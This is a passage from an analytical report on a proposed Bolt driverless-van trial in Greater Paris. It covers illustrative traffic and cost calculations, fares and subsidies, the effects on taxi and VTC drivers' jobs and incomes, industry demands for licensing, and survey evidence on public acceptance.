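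The following example uses illustrative figures. One passenger travels 5 km in a van that drives 40% of its total distance empty. The van therefore drives 5 ÷ 0.6 = 8.3 km. If a quarter of such passengers leave a car at home, they avoid an average of 1.25 km of driving per trip, and traffic grows by 7.1 km. In general, the traffic added per passenger is

$$\Delta = \frac{L}{n(1-e)} - c\,a,$$

where $L$ is the length of the route with passengers on board, $n$ is the number of passengers, $e$ is the share of distance driven empty, $c$ is the share of passengers who leave a car at home, and $a$ is how far each of them would have driven.

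If three passengers share a slightly longer route of 6 km, the van drives 10 km, or 3.3 km per passenger. With the same allowance for cars left at home, each passenger adds 2.1 km of traffic. The allowance matters much less than sharing. Even if every solo passenger left a car at home, each trip would still add 3.3 km, because the van drives part of the distance empty and the passenger's own car would not have.

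### Fares, sharing and trips to stations

The table extends the example to a lower fare and to a service that only takes people to and from a station. All the figures are illustrative. In the station cases, passengers who leave a car at home would otherwise have driven 12 km to work, and half the van's driving is empty because commuters mostly travel in the same direction at the same time.

| Case | Van km per passenger | Car km avoided per passenger | Change in traffic |
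|---|---|---|---|
| Alone for 5 km, 25% leave a car at home | 8.3 | 1.25 | +7.1 |
| Same trip at a lower fare, 10% leave a car at home | 8.3 | 0.5 | +7.8 |
| Three share a 6 km route, 25% leave a car at home | 3.3 | 1.25 | +2.1 |
| Alone for 2 km to a station, 25% leave a car at home | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Three share a 3 km route to a station, 25% leave a car at home | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

A lower fare could greatly increase the number of trips, though it barely changes the traffic from each one. If halving the fare doubled bookings, it would roughly double the added traffic. The partners could limit this by charging less for shared rides than for solo ones, and by setting fares above the bus fare where bus service is good.

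The station service reduces traffic only if passengers share vans and some of them switch to the train instead of driving the whole way. If they would otherwise have driven just 2 km to the station car park, even the shared service would add 1.5 km of traffic per passenger. An evaluator should therefore ask passengers about their entire journey, not just the part in the van.

Getting strangers to share a driverless vehicle can be difficult. Waymo's cars carried an average of 1.4 passengers per trip, counting couples and families travelling together. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a 2026 survey of 8,567 American adults in which 25% said they would be comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle, but only 16% with strangers. People in Greater Paris share trains and buses with strangers every day, which may make them more willing. But a driverless van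 at midnight would have fewer witnesses than a train carriage and no staff on board.

Much also depends on the rules. *On The Impact of Replacing Private Cars with Autonomous Shuttles* (2023) simulates individual travellers and up to 100,000 shared driverless shuttles, though not in Greater Paris. It assumes that idle shuttles park nearby, which keeps empty driving rare, unlike in Waymo's experience. Even with that advantage, the fleet brought significant improvements without peaks only in the scenario that banned private cars. Very few rides had more than four passengers at a time. With a smaller fleet, the shuttles still carried single passengers until no shuttles were left. Bolt's booking software could also assign vehicles to single passengers unless its designers gave priority to filling seats.

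The Métropole has not proposed banning private cars, so it should not expect results like those in the most favourable scenario. *Semi-on-Demand Off-Peak Transit Services with Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) examines a more modest model for Munich, in which vehicles combine a fixed route with detours for passengers who request them. Such a service would be easier to connect with trains than one that goes anywhere, and it would keep passengers together on the busiest part of the route.

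### From 33 vans to 10,000

Waymo's cars in California averaged about 75,000 km each in 2025, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*. If Bolt's 33 vans matched that, they would drive 6,800 km a day, or 0.007% of the 100 million km that cars drive daily in the Paris region, according to Bekka and colleagues. On the 5 km example, the vans would carry around 800 solo passengers a day. If a third of those passengers switched from public transport, as in ADEME's survey, buses and trains would lose about 270 passengers a day across five municipalities.

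A fleet of 10,000 would be a tenth of the 100,000 vehicles Bolt wants on its platform by 2035. It would drive about 2.1 million km a day, slightly less than Uber's drivers did in the region in 2017. If everyone travelled alone, as in the first row of the table, the fleet would add about 1.7% to regional traffic and take some 80,000 passengers a day from public transport. That is around 1% of the region's public transport journeys, but much of the loss could fall on a few suburban bus routes. Operators may then run fewer buses for the remaining passengers.

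The same 10,000 vans could cut traffic by about 1% if they all carried three people at a time to stations. But they would need a million passengers a day, 13 times the number of taxi trips that Thomas and Seng recorded in the region. There are probably too few trips to stations for a fleet that size, so Bolt would have to look for other business. A successful station service with 33 vans would therefore not show that 10,000 vans would reduce traffic.

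Regional averages also hide local effects. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026), San Francisco's latest congestion report attributes about half of the increase in congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing and says it is reasonable to expect something similar from robotaxis. The city has not measured how much robotaxis contribute to congestion. In Greater Paris, vans waiting outside a station at 6 p.m. could delay buses even if the region's total traffic hardly changed.

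Abdelhalim, writing for the Eno Center, proposes a per-mile road charge for commercial robotaxi fleets. These fleets are electric, so they pay no fuel tax, and they often avoid parking fees by staying on the move. A charge on empty driving would address the problem more directly. At an illustrative €0.20 per empty kilometre, it would add €0.67 to the solo trip in the example. Bolt could lower the cost by parking the vans between bookings or filling more seats.

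### The cost with and without a driver

Waymo does not publish a cost per kilometre. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results within a group of businesses called Other Bets, which lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.6 billion. That loss includes spending on research and expansion, so it does not show whether an established service can make money in one city.

The table below is an illustrative estimate for a van that runs 12 hours a day at an average of 20 km/h. Staffing those hours costs €96,000 a year, as in the earlier calculation for safety operators. An ordinary van costs €50,000 and a driverless one €100,000, and each lasts five years. The driverless van has higher running costs because someone else has to do the cleaning and charging that a driver does now.

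| Cost per km driven | Employed driver | Safety operator on board | One remote operator per ten vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator | €1.10 | €1.10 | €0.11 |
| Vehicle | €0.11 | €0.23 | €0.23 |
| Energy, cleaning, repairs, insurance and depot | €0.25 | €0.40 | €0.40 |
| Total | €1.46 | €1.73 | €0.74 |
| 5 km trip, including empty driving | €12.20 | €14.40 | €6.20 |

The driverless van costs more than an ordinary one while it carries a safety operator. The early accounts will therefore be a poor guide to the final business, as in Zagreb, though they can still show the cost of cleaning, charging and repairs.

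Bolt's current drivers are self-employed and also cost it less than employed drivers would. Under an agreement of December 2023, platforms must pay a self-employed VTC driver at least €9 per trip after commission. On the figures above, a driverless van would save Bolt less than €3 on a trip at that price, and nothing if one remote operator could look after only two vans. Self-employed drivers also bear the cost of waiting for passengers, which Bolt would have to bear for a fleet it owned.

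Companies closely guard the number of vans per remote operator. When San Francisco's elected supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, the company declined to share it, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. The Métropole could make disclosing this ratio a condition of the trial.

Cheaper vehicles would also save money, but less than removing the driver. Yicai Global's *Baidu's Robotaxi App Apollo Go Gathers Steam With Discounts Despite Complaints* puts the price of a robotaxi from the Chinese company Baidu at 200,000 yuan, about $27,500. Based on the table, a driverless van for €25,000 would save another €0.17 per kilometre. Stellantis is unlikely to match that price with a few dozen converted vans.

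### What off-peak trips could earn

On the same figures, an hour of service costs about €15 with remote operators and €29 with an employed driver. If the van carries passengers from a suburban station at night for €2 each, roughly the price of a bus ticket, it needs seven or eight passengers an hour to cover its costs without a driver, and about 15 with one. At €7 per trip, it needs just over two trips an hour without a driver, but night workers would then pay far more than for a bus.

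If only three people an hour travel at the €2 fare, a public authority would have to contribute about €3 per passenger for the driverless van and nearly €8 for the van with a driver. Automation could make a night service much cheaper to subsidise without making it profitable. This is the best economic case for the kind of trips the partners describe, and it suggests that the customer would be Île-de-France Mobilités.

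Small services would save less. If six vans need two people in the control centre, the cost rises to €20 an hour and the subsidy to between €4 and €5 per passenger. A night service therefore needs to share its remote staff with a larger operation.

### How many drivers there are, and what they earn

France had more than 71,000 VTC (private-hire) drivers active on platforms and nearly 63,000 taxis in 2024, according to *Les taxis et VTC* (2026) by the Observatoire national des transports publics particuliers de personnes. In 2017, when France had 26,000 active VTC drivers, 15,000 to 17,000 drivers used Uber in the Paris region on an average day. If the region still has the same share of the country's VTC drivers, it has at least 40,000 today. Paris and its suburbs also have roughly 20,000 taxis.

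VTC drivers are in a weak position even before robotaxis arrive. Babeau reports that their number nearly tripled between 2017 and 2024, while the number of trips was no higher in 2025 than in 2019. He puts their average income at €6 an hour after commission, costs and social charges, well below the minimum wage for employees. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because the taxi industry supported his paper and benefits when its competitors look bad. But low earnings are to be expected when the number of drivers grows much faster than the number of trips.

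Drivers in this position could lose a lot from a small fall in demand. A driver who takes €20 an hour after commission and spends €14 of it on the car and social charges keeps €6. If bookings fall by 10% and the costs stay the same, the driver keeps €4, a third less. In practice some costs, such as electricity, would fall too.

### Driver incomes where robotaxis operate

In the United States, Gridwise, which makes an app for ride-hailing drivers, found that hourly pay fell between July 2024 and July 2025 in all four robotaxi cities it studied, by between 3.8% in Phoenix and 6.9% in San Francisco, while pay rose by 1.0% nationally (The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*). By the last quarter of 2025, the falls were smaller, at 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix, against a national rise of about 1.8%. Drivers in robotaxi markets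 also completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year before, twice the national decline (The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*).

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* shows quite different results for San Francisco over a longer period, comparing the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter, although the median price for passengers stayed at $16.95. The platforms cut their median share of the fare from 19.0% to 10.2%. Across five robotaxi cities, this share fell by 17.6%, while it rose by 6.9% nationwide.

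One explanation is that Uber and Lyft took a smaller commission to compete with Waymo without losing drivers. Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Drivers may also have worked longer hours, or some may have left, leaving more work for the rest, so higher quarterly earnings do not mean that every driver gained.

Paris drivers may not have the same protection as those in San Francisco, where the robotaxi company and the platforms that depended on drivers were rivals. Bolt intends to offer both driverless vans and human drivers on one app, and it could give its own vans the easiest and most profitable trips. Local authorities could require it to publish how it divides bookings between vans and drivers. Competition from Uber and G7 might also discourage Bolt from treating its drivers badly, since they can switch to another app.

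### Jobs lost and created

Running 33 vans for 12 hours a day takes about 79 full-time safety operators, the same as the number of drivers it would take. The first phase of the trial would therefore create at least as much work as it displaced. After the operators leave, the work would mainly be remote assistance and running the depot. If there were one remote operator for every ten vans and one depot worker for every five, for example, the fleet would need about 27 people.

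On the same ratios, 10,000 vans would need about 7,200 workers and do driving that would otherwise take 24,000. Some passengers would switch from buses or their own cars, so not all 24,000 jobs would be lost. If half the passengers came from taxis and VTCs, the region would lose the equivalent of 12,000 full-time drivers, about a fifth of its roughly 60,000 current taxi and VTC drivers. If most drivers kept working with fewer bookings, the loss would be spread over many more people.

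The new jobs might not go to the same people. A taxi driver has the right licence for remote assistance, but the control centre might be in another town, or the job might require night shifts at a screen. Depot jobs would be closer to what drivers already do. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), the researcher Leah Kaplan says it is easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing before." One of these is helping an older passenger from the front door to the van, and Bolt has not said who would do this in Greater Paris.

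### What taxi organisations, the minister and Bolt want

The taxi industry's main demand is control over the number of commercial autonomous vehicles. The paper that UNIT supported proposes a licence for each one, with a cap and local quotas that municipalities and other local authorities would set. A taxi licence could become an autonomous taxi licence, but a VTC could not become driverless without one. The paper also calls for rules on where remote supervisors work and where companies store data.

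Licences would give local authorities power over traffic, which safety approval does not. Converting taxi licences would also compensate people who paid a lot for them. But it would put Bolt at a disadvantage to taxi companies, especially G7, which has its own driverless project. VTC drivers would get little, since they have no such licence to convert. A fairer system could auction some of the permits and use the money to retrain taxi and VTC drivers.

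The transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, has tried to reassure taxi drivers without promising them a limit on numbers. Kapela reported that he told the October conference that their job involves human contact and helping passengers as well as driving, which is why he avoids the word robotaxi. The idea that VTAs would only complement taxis and VTCs is more plausible for a night service in a thinly populated area than in Clichy, where a resident can already book a taxi or a VTC at any hour.

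Bolt's chief executive, Markus Villig, said in the joint release that autonomous vehicles "will only matter if they solve real transport problems." Bolt's target for 2035 goes far beyond filling gaps in the network, but, as San Vicente noted, there is no firm order behind it, so drivers have time to negotiate. They would have more influence before the municipalities agree to routes than after Bolt has bought a large fleet.

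Opposition can also become physical. Some London taxi drivers have discussed staging minor collisions and blinding robotaxis' sensors, according to *À Londres, des chauffeurs de taxi sont prêts à une guérilla* (Baut, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation. French taxi drivers have blocked roads and stations in past disputes with Uber. In a trial with 33 vans, a few people could disrupt the service and spoil the data, which gives the Métropole a reason to involve drivers early.

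### Public acceptance

American surveys suggest that concern about jobs extends well beyond drivers. The Star's *Robotaxis could see 'public backlash' amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) reports that in a national sample of 4,631 adults, about 85% believed widespread use of driverless cars would cause job losses, and more than 70% either thought the vehicles were a bad idea for society or were unsure. Opinion can be warmer where people see robotaxis every day. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that 54% of the city's political moderates were in favour, 10% were against and 35% had mixed feelings, although progressives were more suspicious.

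Familiarity seems to make people much more comfortable with autonomous vehicles. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in one would be comfortable riding alone in one, against 21% of those who had not. Part of the gap must exist because confident people try the service first. Offering free rides to a random sample of residents would show how much the experience itself changes people's minds.

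People who approve of driverless vehicles do not always use them. The USC Schaeffer Center reported that 5% of Los Angeles residents had taken a robotaxi in the past year, compared with about 28% who had used ride-hailing with a driver. In Greater Paris, residents could welcome the vans and still take the bus, as many passengers on line 490 said they would.

Three quarters of the Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were just as likely to want this as those who had not. The Greater Paris partners have promised to work with municipalities but have not described any role for residents in choosing routes or deciding whether to expand the trial.
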